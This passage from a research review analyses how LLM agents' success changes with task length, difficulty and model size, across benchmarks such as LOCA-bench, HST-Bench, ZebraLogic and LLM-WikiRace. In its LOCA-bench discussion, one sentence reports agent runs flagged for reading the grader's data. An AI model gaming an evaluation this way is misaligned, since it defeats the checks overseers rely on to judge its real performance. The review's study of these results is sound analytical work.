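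The result changed when Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to think before answering. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The harness also deleted the reasoning from previous turns, and the models did not refer back to their old answers when they worked on a new one. Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors.

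Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up even four numbers without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could add up more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 2,176. Since V3 and R1 are the same size, the difference comes entirely from post-training and test-time compute. Even with reasoning, larger Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models still had longer horizons when given ten words per turn.

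Other experiments suggest that reasoning is a less complete cure than the running sum implies. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers to make 24. The table shows the share of correct answers for three pairs of models. (The GPT-OSS models are mixtures of experts, so their sizes are total parameters.)

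| Model | No failed solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 42% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 77% | 57% | 57% |
| Nemotron 7B | 75% | 46% | 35% |
| Nemotron 32B | 80% | 57% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 33% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 78% | 43% | 25% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that size does not substantially reduce the harm. This is fair, since even the larger models lost at least 20 points after one failed solution. But the larger model in each pair was then 10 to 15 points ahead, although the two were nearly equal without a failed solution. A test that includes no failed solutions would miss this advantage. However, the advantage is not reliable, since Qwen3-32B lost nearly all of it after a second failed solution.

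The failed solutions came from the three best open-weight models on each task, so most models were responding to another model's mistakes. Telling the models explicitly that a solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. GPT-5 and two Gemini models lost at most 8 points, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on competition mathematics, where their initial accuracy was close to the maximum.

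The two studies may disagree because models can ignore earlier work more easily in one task than in the other. In the running sum, an old total is a short number that the model can leave out of its reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine a whole failed attempt at the same problem, and their new solutions were closer to it in structure than solutions they wrote from scratch were. A search agent could face either situation. A wrong page it opened earlier may be easy to ignore, but a wrong theory about who designed the footbridge can affect every later query.

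*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested whether any extra text harms a model as much as its own failed attempts do, using code models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models scored 6.1 points lower with their own failed program in context, whereas successful programs for other tasks did not lower scores. The harm was clear at 1.5B and 3B but had disappeared by 7B.

Removing old text can therefore help if the agent no longer needs it. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it was given only its most recent turns, which are enough to keep a running total. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the history made success fall faster as tasks got longer. A search agent that no longer has a record of which pages it has read may open them again.

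### Recovery in real agent runs

In real tasks, agents can sometimes undo their mistakes. If an agent recovers from a share r of its errors, only the remaining errors are fatal, and its 50% horizon becomes roughly

H = 0.69/((1 − p)(1 − r))

At 99% accuracy, recovering from half of all errors raises the horizon from 69 steps to about 138, the same gain as halving the error rate. A larger model could therefore have a longer horizon because it makes fewer mistakes or because it notices more of them.

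*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents using models such as Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and runs on software and computer-use tasks also had labels for every step.

| Measure | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
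| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a mistake | 72% | 19% |

Neither assumption of the horizon formula holds here, because another error is 11 to 14 times as likely after an error, and many runs succeed after a mistake. The first result does not prove that errors cause more errors, since hard tasks and weak models would also produce mistakes in clusters. Sinha and colleagues provided better evidence of causation by planting errors. They also roughly classified annotated failures from three agent benchmarks by hand, and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled self-conditioning. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in tool use. After one call departs from the usual route to a solution, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

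Recovery depended heavily on feedback. The software agents overlooked their own mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but fixed fewer of them, because the environment provided less feedback on whether a repair had worked. Web search is probably similar to computer use. An agent that picks the wrong engineer from the firm's list gets a normal page about the wrong person and no error message. These figures pool many models, so they don't show whether larger ones recover more often.

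Step accuracy can also vary because some steps are harder than others. *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. If a task has a hundred trivial steps and one difficult choice, adding another hundred trivial steps barely changes the success rate, while adding a second difficult choice could halve it. Average step accuracy on one task may therefore poorly predict the horizon on another.

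### Loss of accuracy in long contexts

A longer search also gives the model more text to read, which can lower its accuracy even when the text contains no mistakes. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts needed for a problem and the question about them. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still copy out the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when Du and colleagues prevented the model from attending to the filler. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini mostly lost less than 10 points with blank filler, but Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on MMLU at the longest setting. All of these models are now old, and Sinha and colleagues' results with error-free histories suggest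 that larger models suffer less from length.

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured the effect in agents. The benchmark has 15 types of office task, such as compiling an exam timetable from course announcements and emails. The researchers add courses, messages or products to the environment but keep the instructions the same. An environment's size is the number of tokens of tool output an agent would need to read, and it ranges from 8,000 to 256,000. Each size has 75 tasks, and a program checks whether the agent left the files and databases in the right state.

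| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 did about equally well in the smallest environments, but GPT-5.2 was 31 points ahead at 128K. The lead shrank to 19 points at 256K because Kimi's score was already near zero and couldn't fall much further, though the lead kept growing when measured in log-odds. These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the models come from different developers and differ in how much text they can take in. DeepSeek's limit was 130,000 tokens, after which the harness cut off the oldest text, so some of the drop in its score may come from lost information.

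Newer results show that changing the harness, while keeping the same model, can prevent most of the drop in success on larger tasks. In *Context as an Environment*, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.8-Max on the two largest LOCA-bench settings with four ways of managing its text. When the harness periodically replaced the history with a summary, success fell from 86.7% at 128K to 65.3% at 256K. When the model could write programs that handled tool results outside its context, and could retrieve old text exactly, success fell only from 89.3% to 86.7%.

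Lin and colleagues also ran other models in their best harness. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, fell from 37.3% to 22.7%, a much larger drop than Qwen3.8-Max's. The difference may not be due to size, because Qwen3.7-Max, the previous version of Qwen3.8-Max, fell by even more percentage points, from 78.7% to 60.0%. *Folio* (Ruan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar dependence on the harness for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which solved between 49 and 66 of 75 LOCA-bench tasks. Those totals include runs that the benchmark flagged for reading the grader's data, as many as 27 for one harness.

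LOCA-bench combines several problems that the controlled experiments separate. A larger environment means more text and more steps in which to make a mistake. Zeng and colleagues found agents that read values correctly but then copied them wrongly, including one that recorded a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 as 2.46. They also found that for most models, the number of tool calls stopped rising once the environment passed 96,000 tokens, even though there was more to examine. In one case, an agent looking for products that met certain criteria fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Stopping there would have made it fail even if it had read all 100 entries correctly.

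## How the gap between small and large models changes with difficulty

LOCA-bench makes tasks harder in a controlled way but compares models from different developers, and the running-sum experiment compares sizes within a family without involving search. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to combining controlled difficulty with a comparison inside one family. It tested agents built on four Qwen3 models, with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on 354 search tasks and 399 coding tasks that ranged from trivial to very hard.

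### Qwen3 agents on tasks timed by people

HST-Bench measures difficulty by human solution time. For most tasks, at least three paid annotators with degrees in computer science or a related field found the answer while being timed. Their average time determined which of five bins the task went into, and each bin's upper limit is about five times that of the previous bin. The tasks come mostly from older benchmarks. The table shows where most of the tasks in each bin come from and how many the 32B agent solved.

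| Average human time | Search tasks | 32B agent | Coding tasks | 32B agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | PopQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 87.5% | Multiple-choice questions | 95.0% |
| 6 to 30 seconds | HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 87.5% | MBPP (short Python exercises) | 79.7% |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | HotpotQA | 68.8% | MBPP | 67.5% |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | GAIA (multi-step tasks for AI assistants) | 32.9% | LeetCode, medium (programming problems) | 27.2% |
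| 12.5 to 60 minutes | Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 12.5% | LeetCode, hard | 22.8% |

Alazraki and colleagues conclude that small agents nearly match large ones on simple tasks but fall far behind on complex ones. In search, the 4B agent's success rate fell from 87% of the 32B agent's on the easiest tasks to 25% on the hardest. In coding, it fell from 92% of the 32B agent's to 17%.

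These percentages are ratios of one success rate to another, and the picture is less uniform in absolute terms. (The 4B agent's totals are worked out from the published ratios.)

| Tasks | 4B solved | 32B solved | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest search (80) | 61 | 70 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| Hardest search (32) | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Easiest coding (80) | 70 | 76 | 8 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
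| Hardest coding (79) | 3 | 18 | 19 | 0.17 | 2.0 |

For search, the larger model's lead in percentage points did not grow. The drop to 25% comes from one correct answer by the 4B agent against four by the larger one, so one more success by the 4B agent would have doubled the figure to 50%. The coding result is more reliable, because the difference between 3 and 18 is unlikely to be luck and the lead grew on all three measures.

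Alazraki and colleagues found that larger agents finished in fewer steps than smaller ones only on the easiest tasks, where this might justify their higher price. As tasks got harder, agents of every size used more tokens, and the larger agents often used at least as many as the smaller ones. The researchers priced the 32B model at $0.36 per million tokens and the 4B model at $0.05, so a run of the same length costs about seven times as much with the larger model.

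Of the 32 hardest search tasks, the 32B agent solved four, and the smaller agents between them solved four that it failed. Some of this is luck, because each agent tried each task once, but the researchers also found that the 32B agent sometimes failed by answering from memory without searching, or by overcomplicating a simple question. When asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, it planned to look up her date of death and leave out any posthumous releases from 2009. The 8B agent planned to count the albums listed on Wikipedia, and got the right answer.

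A system called SALE takes advantage of this. All four agents write a short plan for a task and score one another's plans, and SALE then runs the agent whose plan best balances quality and cost. SALE solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the 32B agent alone, and cut spending by 42%. On coding tasks, it solved 61.1%, compared with 58.4%, and cut spending by 25%.

### What else changes between the easy and hard bins

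The larger agent's advantage on the hardest search tasks could come from expert reasoning or stored knowledge, even if both agents search equally well. The easiest tasks are questions such as who directed a certain film, while the hardest are all chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. One task, probably from that set, asks which part of the body would lose feeling after a stroke at the tip of a particular artery in the brain. The 32B agent searched three times and still chose the wrong answer. To answer correctly, an agent has to work out how that artery's territory maps onto the body, and a longer search would not necessarily help.

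The middle bins avoid most of this problem. HotpotQA supplies 88% of the search tasks in the second bin and 98% in the third, and almost all the coding tasks in both come from MBPP. From the second bin to the third, the 32B agent's success rate fell by 19 points on the search tasks and 12 points on the coding tasks, so human time predicts difficulty within one kind of task. Comparing the 4B and 32B agents across these two bins would therefore be a better test than comparing them across the two extreme bins, although it would cover a much narrower range of difficulty.

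The multiple-choice questions make the gap look smaller than it is at the easy end of the coding results. Most of the published examples have two options, so an agent that guesses at random gets about half of them right, which helps the weaker agent more.

Human time also combines searching, reading results, thinking and, for coding tasks, writing the program. It excludes reading the question, which the annotators did before starting the stopwatch. On search tasks, they could paste the question into Google or Bing and take the answer from the AI-generated summary, so a question that took six seconds may be one that another language model answered. The researchers discarded times from wrong answers, so a question that most people fail but a few solve quickly would count as easy. The annotators' times agreed well with one another, so the measure is repeatable, but it doesn't show how much each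 of these factors contributes.

The agents also sent their questions to a separate search agent and read its replies, instead of browsing the web themselves. In the footbridge example, an agent would ask the search agent for the designer's name and never see the sixty links. HST-Bench tests how well an agent breaks up a problem and uses the answers, but barely tests how well it chooses which links to follow.

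The four Qwen3 models differ in more than size. Alazraki and colleagues describe them as consistently trained, but according to the Qwen team's 2025 technical report, the 32B model went through a full course of reinforcement learning, while the 4B, 8B and 14B models learned mainly by imitating larger models, a method called distillation. It is unclear which way this biases the comparison. Distillation can make a small model unusually good for its size, but the copied skills may hold up less well on tasks unlike those the model was trained on, which would produce the same pattern as a real effect of size.

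### Browser agents with the same training data

In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed that last difference by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on identical data, most of it recordings of GPT-5.4 completing tasks on websites. The original Qwen3.5 models may still differ in their earlier training. The resulting agents look at screenshots of a browser and click, type and scroll. The table shows their success rates on three benchmarks of web tasks, averaged over three runs, and the 27B agent's lead over the 4B agent.

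| Benchmark | 4B | 9B | 27B | Gap in points | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 80.8% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 8.5 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 57.3% | 63.4% | 72.3% | 15.0 | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | 27.4% | 32.3% | 40.2% | 12.8 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

The ratio falls as the three benchmarks get harder, just as it does on HST-Bench, but the larger agent's advantage in log-odds stays about the same. The difference between 0.7 and 0.6 is well within the margin of error.

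Awadallah and colleagues also plotted success against run length, which was capped at 100 actions. Very short runs tended to fail because the agent answered too soon. Success was highest for fairly short runs and fell steadily as runs got longer. The curves for the three sizes were nearly the same over most of the range, and the larger agents did better only among the longest runs.

The length of a run is a poor measure of a task's difficulty because it depends partly on the agent's ability. An agent that takes a wrong turn needs extra steps to recover, and one that never recovers may continue until it reaches the cap. Run lengths are therefore weak evidence for the apparent pattern that model size makes little difference until a task gets very long.

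Plotting success against run length can hide a large model's big advantage. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and both succeed in 90% of their short runs and 20% of their long ones. The large agent has 80 short runs and 20 long ones, so it solves 72 + 4 = 76 tasks. The small agent gets lost more often and has 50 of each, so it solves 45 + 10 = 55. The plot would show identical lines for the two agents, even though the large one solves 21 more tasks. This happens because the plot compares different tasks at each length. At least 30 of the small agent's long runs are on tasks where the large agent's run was short.

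The same problem affects claims about efficiency. In its main text, the paper reports that larger agents take fewer steps on average and suggests that efficiency is part of what makes them better. Its appendix more convincingly attributes the difference to smaller agents failing more often, since failed runs are long. On tasks that agents of all three sizes solved, they took almost the same number of steps, though the 4B agent took slightly more on WebTailBench. Similarly, larger Qwen3 agents did not have shorter runs on hard tasks.

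A fair comparison needs a measure of difficulty that is fixed before the agents start, such as human time or the shortest possible path. Awadallah and colleagues also ranked the tasks by how often agents solved them, and found that larger agents solved more of the hardest ones. This is closer to a fair comparison, but the ranking partly determines the result because it is based on the same attempts it is used to explain.

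### Logic puzzles with a known number of possibilities

In a logic puzzle, researchers can calculate exactly how many possible answers there are. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, wrote a program that generates puzzles about a row of houses. Each house has an occupant with a name, a favourite drink, a hobby and so on, and a list of clues such as "Arnold is not in the first house" leaves only one valid arrangement. With N houses and M attributes, the number of possible arrangements is

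(N!)^M

where N! is the number of ways to order N things. Three houses with three attributes give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 arrangements, while six houses with six attributes give more than 10^17. The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each combination of two to six houses and two to six attributes.

The models had no tools and every clue was in the prompt, so the puzzles test search through possibilities in the model's own reasoning, and stored knowledge helps little. The first three columns show Llama 3.1 models with one attempt at each puzzle. The last two show GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o with 128 attempts at each puzzle, which counts as solved if any attempt was correct.

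| Possible arrangements | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | GPT-4o-mini, 128 attempts | GPT-4o, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 39.4% | 67.8% | 81.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 0.7% | 10.4% | 22.5% | 61.8% | 92.9% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 10.0% | 49.0% |
| Over 10 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% |

The researchers conclude that a larger model helps when a puzzle has fewer than about a million possibilities, and that the advantage fades beyond that. In the Llama results, the 405B model's lead over the 8B model shrinks from 42 points to 22 and then to almost nothing as the puzzles get harder. But this is largely a floor effect, since scores can't fall below zero. At the second difficulty level, the 405B model solved 63 puzzles and the 8B model solved two, so the ratio between them grew enormously while the gap in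 points roughly halved. At harder levels, all three models score near zero.

The GPT-4o columns show that two models can both score near zero with one attempt per puzzle and still differ widely with more attempts. On the puzzles in the third row, GPT-4o solved 2.5% with one attempt and GPT-4o-mini solved none, but with 128 attempts GPT-4o led by 39 points. Its leads across the four rows with 128 attempts were 0, 31, 39 and 7 points. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these models, so this is not a clean test of size.

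The million-possibility threshold is also specific to one generation of models. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 78.0% of the puzzles in the third row and 42.5% in the last. DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.5% and 28.5%. An earlier version of o1, o1-preview, wrote about 5,300 tokens of hidden reasoning per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 tokens. As in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, reasoning at length helped models much more than increasing their size had.

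The number of possible arrangements is only one source of a puzzle's difficulty. Lin and colleagues also ran Z3, a standard logic solver, on each puzzle and counted how often it reached a contradiction and had to back up. A puzzle with many possible arrangements can produce no contradictions, in which case it can be solved by simple deduction, one clue after another. Accuracy also fell steeply as the number of contradictions rose, and most models struggled once it passed about 20.

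### Very large planning problems

A more recent model could still solve problems far bigger than these. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld, a classic problem in which a planner rearranges towers of labelled blocks and can only move the block on top. The model had to reconstruct the towers from a shuffled list of which block sat on which before it could plan, and it had no outside tools.

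The researchers chose problems for which they could calculate the length of the shortest plan:

shortest plan = (2 × number of blocks to clear away) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

Suppose the goal is to put block 3 on block 16, with seven blocks above block 3 and three above block 16. The planner has to lift ten blocks and put each one on the table, which takes 20 actions. Lifting block 3 and placing it on block 16 takes two more, for a total of 22.

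Two conventional planning programs, with a time limit of 60 seconds, began to have difficulty at about 25 target blocks, while Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for problems with more than 100. When the number of towers, their height and the number of target blocks increased together, the model kept finding shortest plans until the product of the three reached about 40,000, after which it often failed. The researchers describe a sudden switch from perfect plans to complete failure, without a stage in which the plans get longer. Over some range of sizes, though, the model solved some problems and failed others of similar size.

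The claim of near-perfect plans is too strong, because some of the paper's figures do not fit it. In one set of problems, the model solved about 58% but found the shortest plan for only 21%, which would mean that nearly two-thirds of its valid plans were longer than necessary. The model's ability to solve very large problems is well supported.

Gemini 3 Pro is a much newer model than Llama 3.1, but the problems also differ in how much search they require. A Blocksworld problem with hundreds of blocks has an enormous number of possible arrangements, but the model doesn't have to search through them because it can clear one tower at a time without affecting the others. In a logic puzzle, each clue can affect what the others allow. When Bohnet and colleagues made the parts of the Blocksworld problem depend on each other by putting two target blocks in each tower, the share solved with a shortest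 plan fell from 21% to 10%.

The model's reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's length, at about 47 tokens for each action, and failed attempts clustered at the highest token counts. The model may therefore have failed because it ran out of tokens for reasoning or lost track in a very long text, rather than because there were too many possibilities. The study tested only this one model, so it cannot show whether a smaller one would have failed earlier.

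### Does one S-shaped curve fit the results?

A simple model from the theory of exams could explain why the gap seems to grow in one study and shrink in another. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and relates them to the success rate p by

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

As tasks get harder, an agent's success rate follows an S-shaped curve that starts near 100%, drops through the middle and levels off near zero. A more able agent has the same curve shifted towards harder tasks. The log-odds gap between two agents equals the difference in their abilities at every difficulty, but the gap in percentage points varies. With a log-odds gap of 0.7, the stronger agent leads by 1 point when it scores 99%, by up to 17 points when both agents score near 50%, and by about 2 points when it scores 5%.

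In the Fara-1.5 results, the log-odds gap between the small and large models is almost constant across the three benchmarks, so the large model's lead in points is largest on Online-Mind2Web, where the scores are closest to 50%.

HST-Bench is harder to judge. If the log-odds gaps had stayed the same as on the easiest tasks, the 4B agent would have solved about 2 of the hardest search tasks and 8 of the hardest coding tasks, but it solved 1 and 3. Constant gaps would therefore have cut the 4B agent's relative success from 87% to about 49% on search and from 92% to about 43% on coding, which accounts for more than half of the published drop in each case. The rest of the drop could mean that size matters more on harder tasks, but the numbers are small enough for chance to explain it, and the multiple-choice questions probably shrink the gap on the easiest tasks.

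There is also indirect evidence about the second-hardest coding bin. Alazraki and colleagues compared SALE with other programs that choose a model for each task, and one program's average cost implies that it sent almost every task in this bin to the 4B agent. That program solved 12 of the 81 tasks and the 32B agent solved 22, a log-odds gap of about 0.8, which is no larger than the gap on the easiest coding tasks. If the advantage of the larger model does grow with difficulty in these tests, it does not grow steadily.

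The Llama results fit less well. Between the first and second rows of puzzles, the log-odds gap between the 70B and 405B models grew only from 0.7 to 0.9, but the gap between the 8B and 405B models grew from 1.9 to 3.7. The 8B model's accuracy seems to fall more steeply than it would if the models shared the same curve, only shifted. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, as they did in the invented example of models with 95% and 99% accuracy per step.

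In both accounts, the larger model's lead in points is greatest on tasks of medium difficulty. Almost any two curves that fall from 100% to zero would produce this shape, so finding it is weak evidence for either account. The shape does explain how Alazraki and colleagues and Lin and colleagues could reach opposite conclusions about size without disagreeing about how models behave. The larger model could still solve some of the hardest coding tasks on HST-Bench, whereas no Llama model could solve the hardest logic puzzles.

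Gemini 3 Pro's results on Blocksworld are compatible with a much steeper curve, since the model went from success to failure over a fairly narrow range of very large problems. If smaller models have a similar limit at a smaller problem size, the large model would solve nearly all the problems between the two limits and the small one nearly none. The gap there could approach 100 percentage points, but a benchmark that tested only problems below or only problems above that range would not show it.

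## Finding a route through Wikipedia links

*LLM-WikiRace* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how models choose links. The agents on HST-Bench never saw the links on a page, and the logic puzzles had no pages. *LLM-WikiRace* ran more than 20 models on the same 450 tasks, each with a known shortest route, so we can compare performance by path length, model size and knowledge.

### The rules of the game

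In WikiRace, a game people play on Wikipedia, the player starts at one article and has to reach another by clicking links, for example from "Banana" to "Ferrari". In the benchmark, the harness gives the model the titles of the current page and the target, the pages visited so far, and up to 50 numbered links. The model replies with a number, and the harness moves it to the linked page. The game ends when the model reaches the target or has made 30 moves. The model has no search tool and gets no article text, so if the target is "Sječevac", it has to recall or guess that Sječevac is a village in Croatia.

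The game uses a June 2025 snapshot of 549,232 Wikipedia pages, and the player can reach any page from any other by following links. The shortest route is three or four links in the 200 easy games, five or six in the 150 medium ones, and seven or eight in the 100 hard ones. Ziomek and colleagues limited each game to 30 moves because Llama 3.3 70B's success rate had levelled off by that point in a trial.

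About 30% of pages have more than 50 links, and for these the harness shows only the 50 closest to the target, in random order. This help, which no real agent gets, removes the worst options and guarantees that the best link is listed. To check how much it mattered, the researchers kept the best link and picked the others at random. Most scores barely changed, though Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 53% to 33% on medium games. Because the best link was still always listed, the check doesn't show how models would cope with a full list of several hundred links.

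Games with longer routes also tend to have targets that are harder to find. A page eight links away usually has few links leading to it and is often obscure. The target of one eight-link game is Rojhuwas, a village in northern India. GPT-5 solved 92.5% of easy games and 15% of hard ones. If its chance of a fatal mistake had been the same at each link, its success on easy games would imply about 85% on hard ones.

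### Success by model size

| Model | Easy (3–4 links) | Medium (5–6) | Hard (7–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 3B | 47.0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.5% | 9.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.5% | 39.3% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.5% | 22.7% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 80.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 71.5% | 24.7% | 4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.5% | 46.0% | 11% |
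| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 60.0% | 15% |

Larger models did better in all three families on easy and medium games. They also found shorter routes. In the easy games each model solved, Llama 70B averaged 2.5 more moves than necessary and Llama 8B averaged 7.3 more. This probably understates the difference, because the 70B model's average includes harder games that the 8B model failed.

Only the Gemma models allow a fairly clean comparison by size. The 70B Llama model is Llama 3.3, which Meta released only at that size, so it had newer post-training than the smaller Llama models. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the GPT-5 models. GPT-5 nano used about 2,200 tokens per move, compared with about 1,800 for the full model, so it did not reason less, at least by volume.

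Gemini 3 had the best results in the original tests, with 95% on easy games, 66% on medium and 23% on hard. In the later conference version of *LLM-WikiRace*, Gemini 3.1 reached 29% on hard games, though a difference of six games out of 100 could be luck. Both models are now well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, so the 29% reflects what models could do earlier in the year.

### Does size change the level or the slope?

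A larger model could have a fixed advantage at every distance, or its success could also fall more slowly as the target gets further away. The table compares a smaller and a larger model in each of four pairs, the last from Apertus, an open Swiss model family. The log-odds gap cannot be calculated where a model solved nothing.

| Pair | Gap in points: easy, medium, hard | Log-odds gap: easy, medium, hard |
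|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 | 21, 35, 11 | 1.59, 1.52, 1.44 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 20, 30, 7 | 1.10, 1.84, none |
| Gemma 3 4B and 27B | 32, 27, 0 | 1.47, 2.75, none |
| Apertus 8B and 70B | 23, 7, 0 | 0.94, 1.05, none |

The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano in log-odds of success hardly changed with difficulty, even though GPT-5 nano solved 77% as many easy games as GPT-5, 41% as many medium games and 27% as many hard ones. If we take the middle of each difficulty range as its path length, each extra link cut the odds of success by nearly two-thirds for both models. Success fell to 50% at about 4.4 links for GPT-5 nano and 5.9 for GPT-5. The results fit two identical S-shaped curves, with GPT-5's shifted about one and a half links towards harder games.

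In the Llama family, an extra link also cut the 70B model's odds of success by nearly two-thirds, but it cut the 8B model's by about three-quarters. The log-odds gap between the two models was therefore wider on medium games than on easy ones, and the 8B model still solved some of both. For these models, size seems to affect how sharply the odds fall with each extra link as well as how often they succeed overall. The gap grew even more for the Gemma models and hardly changed for the Apertus models.

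The evidence that the Llama gap grows is limited, since the 8B model solved only 14 medium games and the 70B solved 59. If the true gap were constant, chance would still produce a change this large about 7% of the time. The growth also shrank by almost half, for both Llama and Gemma, when Ziomek and colleagues chose most of the links at random. With those links, the 8B model solved 14% of medium games instead of 9.3%.

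The hard games produced too few successes to show how the larger model's advantage changed. GPT-5 nano solved four of them and GPT-5 solved 15, which gives the log-odds gap of 1.44. Two more successes for nano would have made the gap 1.0, and two fewer would have made it 2.2. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.6, so the advantage could have shrunk or grown greatly. Scores of zero are no more informative, because a model with a true success rate of 3% would solve none of 100 games about one time in 20. If Llama 8B had kept the same log-odds gap as on easy games, it would have been expected to solve only about two hard ones.

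The evidence for a higher level is therefore strong, and the evidence for a gentler slope is weak.

### A version with all of English Wikipedia

The size of the advantage also depends on the harness. Hickey, Knight and Bishop (2026), in *Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?*, used 6.9 million articles, allowed 100 moves and showed most models up to 200 links. They also gave models the opening text of the target article and barred them from returning to a page. Llama 405B solved 47% of games, far more than any smaller Llama model. The 70B model solved 8%, the same as the 3B model, while the 8B model solved 10% and the 1B model solved 1%.

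Several differences could explain why the 70B model did so much better on LLM-WikiRace than in the study by Hickey and colleagues. They used Llama 3.1 70B, gave the models longer lists of links, and required them to write out the title of the chosen page instead of its number. Their 3B model often lost by repeatedly naming a page that wasn't on the list. They did not group the games by path length, so their results show how well each model did overall but not how its performance changed as paths got longer.

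E5-Small, an embedding model with 118 million parameters, matched the largest Llama model despite being far smaller. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the harness used these to move to the linked page most similar to the target. E5-Small solved 53% of games when it could compare the opening text of each linked article, but only 17% in a smaller test where, like the LLMs, it had only the titles. E5-Large, with nearly five times as many parameters, also solved 53% with the opening text. For these models, having more text about each linked page mattered much more than size.

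### Knowing the links and choosing among them

Larger models might do better because they remember more of Wikipedia's links. Ziomek and colleagues tested this by asking models whether the first page in each of 1,000 pairs linked to the second. In 200 pairs it did. In the rest, the second page was two, three or four links away, or the link ran only in the opposite direction. The researchers scored the answers with F1 and compared the scores with the models' success in the game.

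Among models not trained for reasoning, larger ones tended to know more links and win more games. Reasoning models won more games than expected from this trend. Llama 3 70B knew about as many links as Gemini 3, but it solved 39% of medium games and 7% of hard ones, while Gemini 3 solved 66% and 23%. Ziomek and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary only up to a point, after which the difference in results comes from planning. They call this difference the planning gap.

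The probe shows that memory of links can't explain everything, but the rest may not all be planning. Gemini 3 differs from Llama in its training data and probably its size, and the game requires knowledge that the probe doesn't test. In one game, Gemini 3 correctly placed Sječevac in Croatia and reached it in five moves. Claude Opus 4.5 placed it in Serbia, moved through pages for Serbian towns, reached the page for Croatia by accident and went straight back to Serbia. A better memory for links might not have corrected that mistake.

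Hickey and colleagues compared two models of the same size. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a version of Llama 70B that DeepSeek retrained to reason, solved 64% of their games, while the ordinary Llama 70B solved 8%. Prompting ordinary models to reason first did not produce a similar gain. The ordinary Llama's score was suspiciously low, so some of the difference may come from the retrained model following the rules more reliably.

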